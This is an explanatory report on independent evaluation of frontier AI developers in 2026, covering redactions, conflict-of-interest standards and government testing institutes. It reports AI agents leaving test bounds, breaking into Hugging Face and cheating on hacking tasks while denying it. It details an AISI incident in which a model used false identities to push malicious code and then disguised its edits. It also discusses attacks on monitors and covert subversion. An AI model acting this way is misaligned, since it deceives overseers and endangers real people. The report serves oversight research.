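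The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy has an early warning threshold for dramatic acceleration of AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the threshold already. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, writing that Anthropic seemed to have crossed it, based on her reading of the company's policy and her colleagues' November report. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

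The timing suggests that METR's work had some influence, though Anthropic may have been heading for that decision anyway.

### The redactions

The November report gives METR's conclusions but omits most of the reasons for them. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, whereas it describes only narrow redactions for the embedded team. It removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Mowshowitz notes that the missing material includes an analysis of bottlenecks. Readers therefore learn that METR saw no obstacle likely to stop further acceleration, but they cannot check which obstacles it considered.

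METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

In the 2025 pilot, by contrast, Anthropic made small redactions and asked METR to comment on them publicly. METR checked their scope, the reasons for them, how they weighed against the public interest, and whether the missing material affected any disagreement. It found the redactions reasonable. In November 2026, METR quoted Anthropic's reason for its redactions without endorsing it, and said that readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

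On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the UK House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the missing information was "highly commercially sensitive" and could accelerate other AI developers. Anthropic would not give the committee the unredacted report or the omitted material. White accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify and called it a trade-off the company was still assessing. White also said that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions.

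There is a decent argument for the redactions, since an account of how one company doubled its pace could help others, including less careful ones, do the same. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its rivals, so an outsider cannot tell which motive was behind any particular cut. The argument is also weaker for withholding the text from a committee than from the general public, because a few members could read the full report in a closed room, though White's letter does not offer this. Mowshowitz accepts the redactions as a condition of getting a report at all, but also backs a proposal that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full version.

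### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Goodfire and Transluce, a nonprofit research lab that builds tools for examining AI systems. The first phase covers alignment and safeguards, both during training and when OpenAI's own staff use the models. Each assessor works within an agreed scope. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes several of the agreements.

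METR's first task is to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model practises on scored tasks. OpenAI chose the run and decided what METR could access. Within those limits, METR chooses what to search for, and it can sample checkpoints and read the training transcripts and monitoring records. METR and OpenAI have also preliminarily agreed on another assessment of OpenAI's monitoring.

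Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it computes an answer. Its researchers will help to monitor and debug training runs, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some findings too. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. If OpenAI directs the work, Goodfire would count as a first party under the ISO/IEC definitions. It may still be useful to OpenAI, but the public should not read the results as an outside check. (OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire declined.)

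Apollo has the most carefully specified job. A team of six will spend four months at OpenAI, assessing whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, which Apollo calls subversion, and whether OpenAI would notice. Apollo set out four claims to test:

1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert.
2. Strong evaluations and red teaming do not bring out subversion.
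3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind subversion.

Apollo will publish one report on training incentives and another on evaluations, internal use and detectability. In each, Apollo will state its methods, its conclusions and the questions it could not assess.

Writing the claims down first makes it harder to change the standard later. It also shows how heavily the third claim depends on the fourth. Suppose Apollo searches n independent runs and finds no attempt at subversion. If the search would catch every attempt, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is about 3/n, or 3 in 100,000 for 100,000 runs. If it would catch only a share d of attempts, the limit becomes 3/(dn). If d is 0.1, the same result allows a rate of up to 30 in 100,000. Nobody knows d for a model that is trying to hide, so a clean record of internal use is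 weak evidence until Apollo can establish how detectable such attempts are. The second claim has a similar weakness, since a model that recognises an evaluation may behave better during it.

The terms for Apollo differ from those METR had for its November report on Anthropic:

| | METR's study at Anthropic | Apollo's pilot at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | About 2.5 full-time equivalents | Team of six |
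| Length | Eleven weeks | Four months |
| Unreleased models | Records and scores only | Can test selected models and checkpoints |
| Redactions | Any non-public information | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| What the evaluator can disclose | That Anthropic redacted material, and whether findings depended on it | How redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them |

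OpenAI's right to request redactions extends to the evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, so Apollo's reports could contain as little supporting evidence as METR's. The rule against removing findings for being unfavourable is welcome but hard to enforce, because embarrassing facts about training are usually also confidential. OpenAI can also ask for publication to be delayed.

Apollo also agreed not to publish information based on discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. A formal statement commits the company in a way that an engineer's casual remark does not. But the company may refuse to attest to the most useful things its employees say. The Anthropic researcher who credited hiring for the speed-up contradicted the explanation that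 METR came to favour, which is useful for readers of METR's report to know. Under Apollo's rule, a similar remark from an OpenAI employee could be published only with OpenAI's attestation or independent proof.

### Altman's pledge

On 12 September, after Amodei's announcement, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Two months later, OpenAI presented the four agreements as a way to meet its commitments under the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge.

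Mowshowitz thinks it plausible that the agreements satisfy the Accord, but says they do not satisfy the pledge, because the assessors lack employee-level access. OpenAI's wording supports this reading, since assessors get "some of the same internal resources" that its researchers use, depending on what each evaluation needs. An employee with broad access can come across a problem that nobody thought to include in an evaluation's scope, such as the message board that models set up inside OpenAI's test systems before the Hugging Face break-in. Mowshowitz reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable, and others criticised the limits on access.

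In OpenAI's defence, it calls this a first phase, it chose credible assessors, and it signed voluntarily. Some of its terms are better than Anthropic's terms for the November study, particularly the right to test unreleased models. So far, though, it has delivered four limited projects, which are narrower than what Altman promised.

### Does more access give more assurance?

The evidence from 2026 makes a fairly strong case for deeper access. Without it, METR would not have seen the two versions of the August report and would have based its estimate of Anthropic's speed on a less informative set of models. Access has also revealed flaws that a company can confirm and fix. In March a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October METR reported finding new weaknesses in a similar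 exercise at OpenAI, carried out with a Redwood Research employee.

These attacks are easier to interpret than the speed estimate. If an evaluator gets past a monitor, the monitor has failed, regardless of the evaluator's judgement. To estimate what share of Anthropic's progress is due to AI, METR had to weigh benchmark trends, interviews and the redacted evidence, and another competent team might have weighed them differently. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said of the October announcement that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, EconoTimes reported.

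Access produces evidence only when an evaluator uses it to test a claim, and that evidence can reassure the public only if people have grounds to believe the result. A company can give an evaluator a laptop and a desk but refuse to share the one document that matters. Even with full access, an evaluator with two and a half staff will leave most of the records unread. If the evaluator finds something, the company may cut the supporting evidence, as Anthropic did. Before accepting that an embedded team has made a company safer, it is worth asking what the company refused to show, who chose the questions, and whether the team could report a problem outside its brief.

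A second evaluator with the same data would help readers judge how much an estimate depends on the team that made it. The two teams could work separately on Anthropic's records and publish both estimates without revealing any confidential material. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it can compare them, but anything it tends to overlook could be missed at both.

Evaluators also have little agreement on what to check a company against, whereas financial auditors have accounting standards. METR had a benchmark index that gave values from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analyst's assumptions, and a threshold on which Cotra, Anthropic and METR's reviewers took three different positions within a week. METR has said it does not claim to have audited anyone, and it called its early 2026 pilot a process with "no established template". The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also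 describes third-party assessment of the most capable models as relatively new, and sees it as a complement to companies' internal safety work.

Apollo's four claims begin to address this problem, because a reader can see what would count as a failure. But the claims still lack pass marks. For example, Apollo has not yet specified how many of the subversion attempts OpenAI would have to detect for the fourth claim to count as true.

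## The AEF-1 standard and the dispute over who counts as independent

Anthropic and OpenAI chose the evaluators they let in during autumn 2026 and kept some control over the terms. By then, the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of twelve organisations, had already written down the conditions that an independent evaluation should meet. It published this standard, AEF-1, on 4 December 2025. Transluce, now one of OpenAI's four assessors, founded and chairs the Forum, according to Transluce's *Governance* page.

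### What AEF-1 requires

AEF-1's full title is *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. It covers independence, access and transparency, and includes a checklist for evaluators to fill in.

The rule on control is pass or fail: the company that provides the system must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator. For other conflicts of interest, AEF-1 requires only that the evaluator disclose them. The checklist and the rules behind it cover:

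- any stake that a competitor of the provider holds in the evaluator
- direct shareholdings, including those of a spouse, an equivalent partner or a dependant
- staff on the evaluation who also work for the provider or its direct competitors.

Suppose a testing firm assesses the CV tool for the hospital. The firm fails AEF-1 if the vendor controls it, but it can still meet the standard if one of its testers also works for the vendor two days a week, as long as the firm discloses this.

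AEF-1 also covers what evaluators could examine and publish. Readers need to know this for each evaluation, because the terms can vary even when the evaluator and the company are the same. When METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, Anthropic could again edit the summary. Anthropic could also veto publication of a review of part of its August risk report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed this right in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* and stated that Anthropic had redacted nothing and that their conclusions had not changed. The report on Anthropic's speed came two weeks later, and the company cut most of the key evidence from it.

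The Forum lists METR, Transluce and SecureBio, all of them evaluators, as early adopters. They can cite AEF-1 in negotiations with developers, but a developer can still refuse.

### The Forum's five conditions for embedded evaluators

On 18 September 2026, after the heads of several AI companies had endorsed embedded evaluation, the Forum published an open letter. More than 100 people signed at first, and the number later passed 200. They include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and Arvind Narayanan, as well as the heads of several evaluation organisations, which stand to gain work if companies agree. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets out five conditions:

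1. Evaluators keep full editorial control, and disclose and reduce conflicts of interest. AI companies do not own or govern them, have no other significant business with them and pay them nothing that depends on the findings.
2. Each company takes in several evaluation organisations with different expertise, and lets them explain where they disagree with each other or with its staff.
3. Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms, and can speak directly to the company's board. The company can redact only through a time-limited process, and only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety.
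4. Companies do not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering results, and evaluators have funding that will survive such results.
5. Evaluators get the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, except to sensitive data about customers and other third parties.

The arrangements of autumn 2026 did not meet all of these conditions. OpenAI's assessors do not have the access that the fifth condition requires. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's November report, which is broader than the third condition allows. That condition might still have permitted many of the same redactions, since a company could present anything that would help its rivals as a matter of intellectual property or public safety.

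Access to the board may be more useful than it looks, because an evaluator with a finding too sensitive to publish could take it to directors who can act on it, much as a bank's internal auditors do.

### Bak-Coleman's objections

Joe Bak-Coleman, a computational social scientist, doubts that the Forum's members are independent. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes a pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. For example, the chief executive of Guidelight, a Forum member, previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics, then ran the AI programme at a charitable funder.

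A second essay, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), criticizes AEF-1 for taking about 19 pages to do what the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors does in one. It also objects that the standard's 39 references are nearly all about AI, with little from the long literature on conflicts of interest.

Bak-Coleman illustrates the gaps with an invented case. A man co-founds an AI company with his sister, using their father's money. He gives her his shares, leaves, and starts an evaluation organisation with a grant from the father's charity. While he is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary, and he also worries that a harsh report would end his access. Bak-Coleman says no specific question in the checklist would catch any of this. The general duty to disclose potential conflicts would still apply, but the evaluator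 would have to decide for himself whether these ties count as conflicts.

#### Past and future jobs

The checklist question about employment covers only people who work for the provider or a competitor at the time of the evaluation. Someone who left the company last month can truthfully answer no, and so can someone about to join it. By contrast, *PNAS*, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences, counts any competing interest from the 48 months before an author submits a paper.

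Bak-Coleman found three people with ties to a company they helped assess. One researcher had consulted for OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion, and OpenAI credited the researcher as a contributor to its safety documentation for GPT-4o. The same researcher later co-wrote a Transluce evaluation that covered GPT-4o. An economist left OpenAI for METR and then worked on METR's report about four companies, including OpenAI. One of the evaluators in METR's study of Anthropic's speed was discussing a job with Anthropic.

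The third case is the most serious, because a person who hopes to be hired has a reason to please the company now. METR correctly answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment. Bak-Coleman knew about the job talks because METR had disclosed them in the same report, which the checklist did not require. Disclosure alone would not be enough under the US accounting profession's code of conduct, which requires an auditor who is discussing a job with a client to tell the firm and come off that client's audit.

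#### Control by a competitor

AEF-1's pass-or-fail rule applies only to control by the company under evaluation. OpenAI could therefore control an evaluator that assesses Anthropic without breaking this rule, although the evaluator would have to disclose any stake OpenAI held. A rival might want a harsh verdict or access to the other company's confidential records.

Bak-Coleman's example is Goodfire, which took an investment from Anthropic in April 2025 and became an assessor for OpenAI in November 2026. He notes that the public record does not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

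When the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology write treatment guidelines, they treat a panel member's tie to a drug company as relevant if the company makes a competing product. The member can join the discussion but cannot vote on the affected recommendations. An evaluation team doesn't vote, but it could apply the same principle by letting someone with such a tie gather evidence while others write the conclusions.

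#### Family and friends

AEF-1 counts shares owned by a spouse or dependant, but the sister in Bak-Coleman's story is neither. The medical editors' rules are surprisingly loose about relatives' money, but they name personal relationships and rivalries as possible conflicts.

Such relationships are common in AI evaluation. METR says that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts staff from AI developers. The newsletter writer SE Gyges thinks this statement understates the problem. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw from evaluating Anthropic if it had to meet the legal standard for accountants, who would generally count as conflicted if they had lived with or dated the people they audit.

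Under METR's conflict-of-interest policy, staff write down every potential conflict and ask whether a reasonable outsider who read the list would trust the assessment materially less. This is a good test, and broader than AEF-1's checklist. But METR applies the test to itself, and people inside a small social circle may be poor judges of how it looks from outside. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts publicly.

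#### The wish to be invited back

An evaluator whose work depends on a company's consent has a reason to avoid annoying the company, even if it isn't paid. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 cannot deal with this, because a checklist can record the terms of the current evaluation but not what the evaluator hopes to get from the company later.

The best evidence of this pressure comes from METR, which admitted that it left some weak or marginal unflattering claims out of its spring 2026 report, partly to keep good relations with companies. Readers cannot check which claims those were.

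Medical journal editors address a similar problem by telling authors to avoid agreements that let a study's sponsor interfere with their access to the data or their freedom to publish. Anthropic's right to veto the October review would have broken that rule, even though the company did not use the veto. But a sponsor can still choose other researchers for its next trial, so medicine has not removed the incentive to please the sponsor either.

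#### Donors with shares

METR takes no cash from AI developers for its evaluations, which protects it from the most obvious conflict of interest. Gyges and Bak-Coleman both examine the indirect sources of its funding.

Gyges' argument centres on Coefficient Giving, a large charitable funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, whose main donors are investors in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Coefficient Giving also funded the Alignment Research Center, from which METR split off. METR has mostly cut its direct funding tie to Coefficient Giving, but Gyges points to $10 million that METR received through a programme at the research organisation RAND, which Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspects that everyone expected the money to reach METR but concedes that this is unprovable.

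Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if investors in oil companies funded the bodies that judged those companies. He anticipates the reply that some of these donors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles, and answers that public trust depends on the structure as well as on motives. Medical research gives some support to the general worry. A Cochrane review he cites found that industry-sponsored drug and device studies reached favourable conclusions more often than other studies did.

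That evidence concerns manufacturers who pay for studies of their own products, a much more direct tie than a donor's shareholding. It is also unclear which way donors would influence an evaluator. Many of them fund AI safety because they think AI is dangerous, so an evaluator that wanted to please them might exaggerate the risks instead of playing them down. Disclosing donors' stakes would at least let readers consider both possibilities, but AEF-1 does not require it.

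Gyges also objects to the free model use, or tokens, that METR accepts from developers for its research, since tokens are what these companies sell. The gift is valuable, as the $600,000 theft in March showed. Some free use is unavoidable when testing a model, just as a laboratory has to get a sample from somewhere. But tokens for METR's other research are a subsidy that a developer could withdraw.

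### Inside knowledge and distance

The usual defence of these ties is that few people can do the work. Someone who has trained large models knows which records a company keeps and where a problem would show up. A former OpenAI employee might have known to ask for the logs of the software service that models used as a message board, but an accountant with no ties to AI companies probably would not have. NTIA also worried that strict independence rules could leave too few people able to do the work.

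This is a strong argument against banning former employees, but Bak-Coleman's comparisons mostly concern milder rules. *PNAS* requires disclosure, and the cardiologists let a conflicted expert speak but not vote. METR could ask about the past four years instead of the present day without losing any staff. Taking someone off an evaluation while they discuss a job with the company would be harder, because METR's teams are small, but the rule would apply to few people at a time.

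Gyges sees METR's small staff as a reason for distrust. METR has about 35 employees, only some of whom evaluate models, while Anthropic employs thousands. In Gyges' view, even a perfectly independent METR could not keep track of what Anthropic was doing. Gyges' essay appeared on 16 September, a month before Anthropic announced its embedded METR team, but a team of six is too small to overcome this objection. Whether anyone can supply more people without creating more serious conflicts of interest is a harder question.

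### Accenture as evaluator and business partner

On the day the Forum published its letter, Anthropic announced that the consulting company Accenture would also evaluate its models. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, which includes red teaming, alignment assessments and tests of safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Accenture's shares rose 7% in extended trading, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic, Accenture To Invest $2 Billion in AI Model Evaluation* (2026).

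The partnership could greatly ease the shortage of staff. Two billion dollars over five years is $400 million a year. If an evaluator cost $500,000 a year, including computing, that would pay for 800 of them, more than twenty times METR's staff. Accenture also knows how businesses use AI, which specialists in catastrophic risk may not.

But Accenture makes money from Anthropic's success. In December 2025 the two companies formed the Accenture Anthropic Business Group, a consulting practice built around Claude, and Anthropic said that about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained to use Claude. A finding that Claude was unsafe would make it harder for those consultants to sell their services. Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025) reported that Accenture had struck a similar deal with OpenAI a few days earlier. Accenture could therefore sell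 AI consulting without Anthropic, but it would still need its clients to have confidence in AI.

Accenture and Anthropic are also rivals. In May 2026 Anthropic and three investment firms launched a company, with about $1.5 billion in committed capital, that puts Anthropic's engineers into mid-sized businesses. Fortune (2026) described the company as a direct competitor to the largest consulting firms. Accenture therefore has some reason to want Anthropic weaker, as well as a reason to stay on good terms with it, and readers of Accenture's evaluations would have to guess which mattered more.

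This arrangement fails the letter's first condition, which rules out other significant business between evaluator and company. It might still satisfy AEF-1. Accenture's annual revenue is around $70 billion, so $200 million a year from Anthropic, if all of it went to Accenture, would be about 0.3% of revenue and would hardly amount to financial control. But Anthropic could be supplying half of the evaluation unit's budget. A rule about control therefore has to specify whether it applies to the whole firm or to the team that does the testing.

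US securities rules generally treat an accounting firm as not independent if it has a direct business relationship with a company it audits. Ernst & Young audited the software company PeopleSoft while also earning money from installing PeopleSoft's products, which is similar to the work Accenture's consultants do with Claude. In 2004 a judge barred Ernst & Young from taking on new listed audit clients for six months as a result.

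Anthropic acknowledged in its announcement that embedded evaluation has no standards yet for access or reporting, and no settled funding system. Accenture is far larger than METR, but it has closer commercial ties to Anthropic and less freedom to publish. Accenture can still find faults that Anthropic needs to fix, and if Accenture publishes a way past a safeguard, others can test it. A favourable verdict from Accenture deserves much less weight than a fault it reports, unless someone with no stake in Claude has repeated the tests.

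### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

An experiment in India shows how much can depend on who chooses and pays the tester. Gujarat requires many industrial plants to have a private auditor measure their pollution each year and report to the state's regulator. Plants traditionally chose and paid their own auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes how the researchers worked with the regulator to change this for some plants.

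The sample was 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to a new system for two years and left the rest under the old one. The new system changed several things together:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant could not pick a lenient one.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool instead of a payment from the plant.
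- Independent technical staff revisited a random sample of plants and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeated ones.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution. The researchers' own measurements showed that 59% did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings were just below the legal limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading complied.

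Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one. Their skill and equipment were the same under both, so a lack of competence cannot explain the false reports.

The plants then cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to lose from an accurate report. The experiment does not show precisely how much each change contributed, because the plants in the new system got all of them.

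### What carries over to AI

Frontier AI companies choose who evaluates them, just as companies chose their auditors under the old Gujarat system. Frontier evaluators are not known to have invented results, as the Gujarat auditors did. The concern with METR or Accenture is which questions they ask, how they word awkward findings and what they leave out. Repeating a measurement can catch a false number, but it does not reveal that the evaluator never ran the most worrying test.

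Pollution measurements are also easier to repeat. A second team can put the same instrument in the same chimney and compare the reading with a legal limit. Evaluators could similarly repeat a fixed set of tests on a fixed version of a model, provided they ran enough cases to allow for chance. But no instrument can measure how much of Anthropic's speed-up came from AI, so a second team could only offer another judgement.

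Random checks also work best on people who file many reports. If an inspector rechecks 10% of reports, an auditor who files 20 false ones has an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of having at least one rechecked, while an evaluator who files three misleading reports a year has a 27% chance. With only a handful of major AI evaluations a year, inspectors would need to recheck most of them to have the same effect.

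Assigning evaluators at random would be difficult for a similar reason. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and many auditors who could do roughly the same job. There are only a few frontier developers, and their evaluators specialise, so a lottery might send biosecurity experts to study deceptive behaviour. It would make more sense for someone other than the developer to choose from the evaluators qualified for each task.

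Changing who pays is more practical. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a central body that would accredit and fund evaluators, so that safety claims no longer rest on companies' own tests or on vendors they pick. This funding would let an evaluator publish a harsh report without losing its income, as the Forum's fourth condition requires. It would also make strict conflict-of-interest rules easier to meet, because steady funding could pay to train people who have never worked for a developer.

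The clearinghouse would still need a way to make AI developers admit its evaluators, because a developer that grants access voluntarily can refuse any evaluator it did not choose. In Gujarat, the law required plants to admit their auditors, and the regulator that received the reports could penalise the plants or shut them down.

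## Government institutes as testers: the United Kingdom and the United States

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are the two best-known government testers of AI. They test frontier models by agreement with the companies that build them. Unlike Gujarat's auditors, they have no legal right of entry, and a company can decline testing without breaking any rule.

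### The two institutes in late 2026

The UK government set up AISI in November 2023. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that the institute relies on developers' goodwill and that only legislation could change this. AISI, however, said in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it was not seeking to mandate requirements, but wanted to help write good practice that could later inform technical standards.

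CAISI is part of NIST, which belongs to the Commerce Department. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). NIST now calls CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

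CAISI has about $15 million for the year, according to *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* in Transformer, an AI policy publication whose main funder is Coefficient Giving. Congress provided $10 million, and the rest is half of a two-year loan from a government technology fund. AISI has more than three times the staff and almost six times as much money, which would be a little under $90 million. Both budgets are small beside the $400 million a year that Anthropic and Accenture plan to spend on evaluation. IFP, a US think tank, argues that $15 million is too little for everything the government expects of CAISI.

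Both institutes concentrate on the most capable models and try to test them before release. In its first year, AISI chose systems likely to match or surpass the best existing ones in general ability. CAISI renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to fit the Trump administration's policy, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). In May 2026, CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

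The institutes' remits differ more than their methods. CAISI's official description, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, directs it towards "demonstrable risks" in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. CAISI must also examine foreign models for hidden backdoors and protect American technology from burdensome foreign regulation. Because of that last duty, it is not an obviously neutral judge of Chinese models, even if its laboratory work is good.

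AISI publishes studies under its own name. In July 2026 it reported that all five frontier models it had tested for cheating on hacking tasks cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Its findings also appear in the documents that companies release with new models. Transformer reported that OpenAI's document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that AISI found and none that CAISI found. This is only weak evidence about CAISI's skill, since CAISI may have given the companies findings that were not published.

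CAISI has had less freedom to publish. In June the administration stopped it from releasing its model assessments. The *CAISI Letter* (Office of Senator Budd, 2026) raised reports of this with two White House officials on 26 June. By late November CAISI's website listed an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June, which suggests that the halt was temporary or did not cover foreign models.

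### Recruits, secrets and shared tools

AISI became competent mainly by hiring people who already had the expertise. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, led OpenAI's governance team and advises the prime minister on AI. Its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The interim director, Adam Beaumont, was chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency. AISI has more than 100 technical staff, many of them from companies, universities and nonprofits.

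The UK's AISI pays technical staff less than the private sector would, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri judge that it has been good at drawing them into government. Early access to unreleased models, which few other employers outside the industry can offer, may partly explain this. AISI also says it built a "unique structure" inside government so that it could operate like a start-up, which implies a criticism of how government normally hires.

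CAISI is small but has some of the strongest technical staff in Washington. Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI, was its head of AI safety in July and had joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation by mid-September. Governments recruit from the same few companies as private evaluators do, and their staff can return to them, so the conflicts of interest that Bak-Coleman found among private evaluators also arise in government.

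Private evaluators find it harder to match governments' access to secrets. To decide whether a model's advice on making a pathogen is dangerous, a tester has to know what would-be attackers can already do and where they get stuck, and governments classify much of that knowledge. In 2024, AISI gave this as a reason for state testing. It also works with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's public authority on cyber defence. CAISI leads only unclassified evaluations, but it coordinates with the defence and energy departments and the intelligence agencies.

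AISI has also built Inspect, a free, open-source framework that gives evaluators a standard way to run a model on a set of tasks, connect it to tools and record what it did. Without a shared framework, each team would write its own software, and their scores might differ for that reason alone. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several national institutes and independent evaluators, including some in the United States, already use Inspect. They argue that it could become the industry standard and make it cheaper to start an assurance firm. More recently, AISI released Transect, which helps evaluators follow an agent's work through a long transcript and check their interpretation against it.

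Institutes have to keep all of this up to date. In July AISI warned that low-budget tests can understate a model's hacking ability and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). An institute with a fixed budget may have to choose between testing many models lightly and testing a few thoroughly.

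### AISI's 122 runs on two practice networks

In late July 2026, AISI compared a new cyber range with one already in use. A cyber range is a simulated network that a model has to break into. Staff ran seven models on the two ranges, 122 times in all. In each run, they gave an AI agent a goal, such as finding a protected piece of data, and left it to work alone over many steps. AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking.

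On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Within about an hour, staff had stopped every run and isolated the machines. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff read the transcripts and found that agents in 10 of the 122 runs had taken a total of 19 actions outside their task on the live internet, some of them aimed at real people.

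In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When somebody publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

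The counts can be broken down by model:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 21% of its runs (95% Wilson interval about 11% to 35%), and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 3% (under 1% to about 15%). These intervals assume that the runs were independent, but some agents influenced others. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts. Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort. The nine Mythos runs that went out of bounds therefore provide less information than nine independent ones would.

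The setup also encouraged the behaviour. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge without leaving the permitted area, though it also misbehaved when its instructions were correct. AISI had not told the agents to leave real people alone, since it thought models with alignment training would not need that instruction. The figures are good evidence that Mythos 5 could behave this way, but a poor estimate of how often it would do so elsewhere.

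AISI conceded that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved. This lapse is worse because the unsanctioned actions took place between 25 and 28 July, after OpenAI had announced on 21 July that its models had broken into Hugging Face during a test. AISI also relied on a general security system to raise the alarm and did not monitor the runs as they happened.

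The institute paused its riskiest hacking tests. It tightened its control of internet access, added live monitoring and changed how it designs evaluations, with help from the NCSC. It resumed most of the work about two months later, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). AISI also planned an independent review by METR, the nonprofit that the companies also use.

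### Joint exercises by ten institutes

Laboratories in other fields check their competence through interlaboratory comparisons. Each laboratory receives the same sample, such as water with a known amount of lead, and reports what it measures. A laboratory whose figure is far from the rest looks for a fault in its equipment or method.

An international network of AI institutes, started in 2024, has come closest to doing this for AI. It has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network has published three joint exercises. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the third, which examined AI agents. The United States did not take part, although the hacking tests used CAISI's version of one benchmark.

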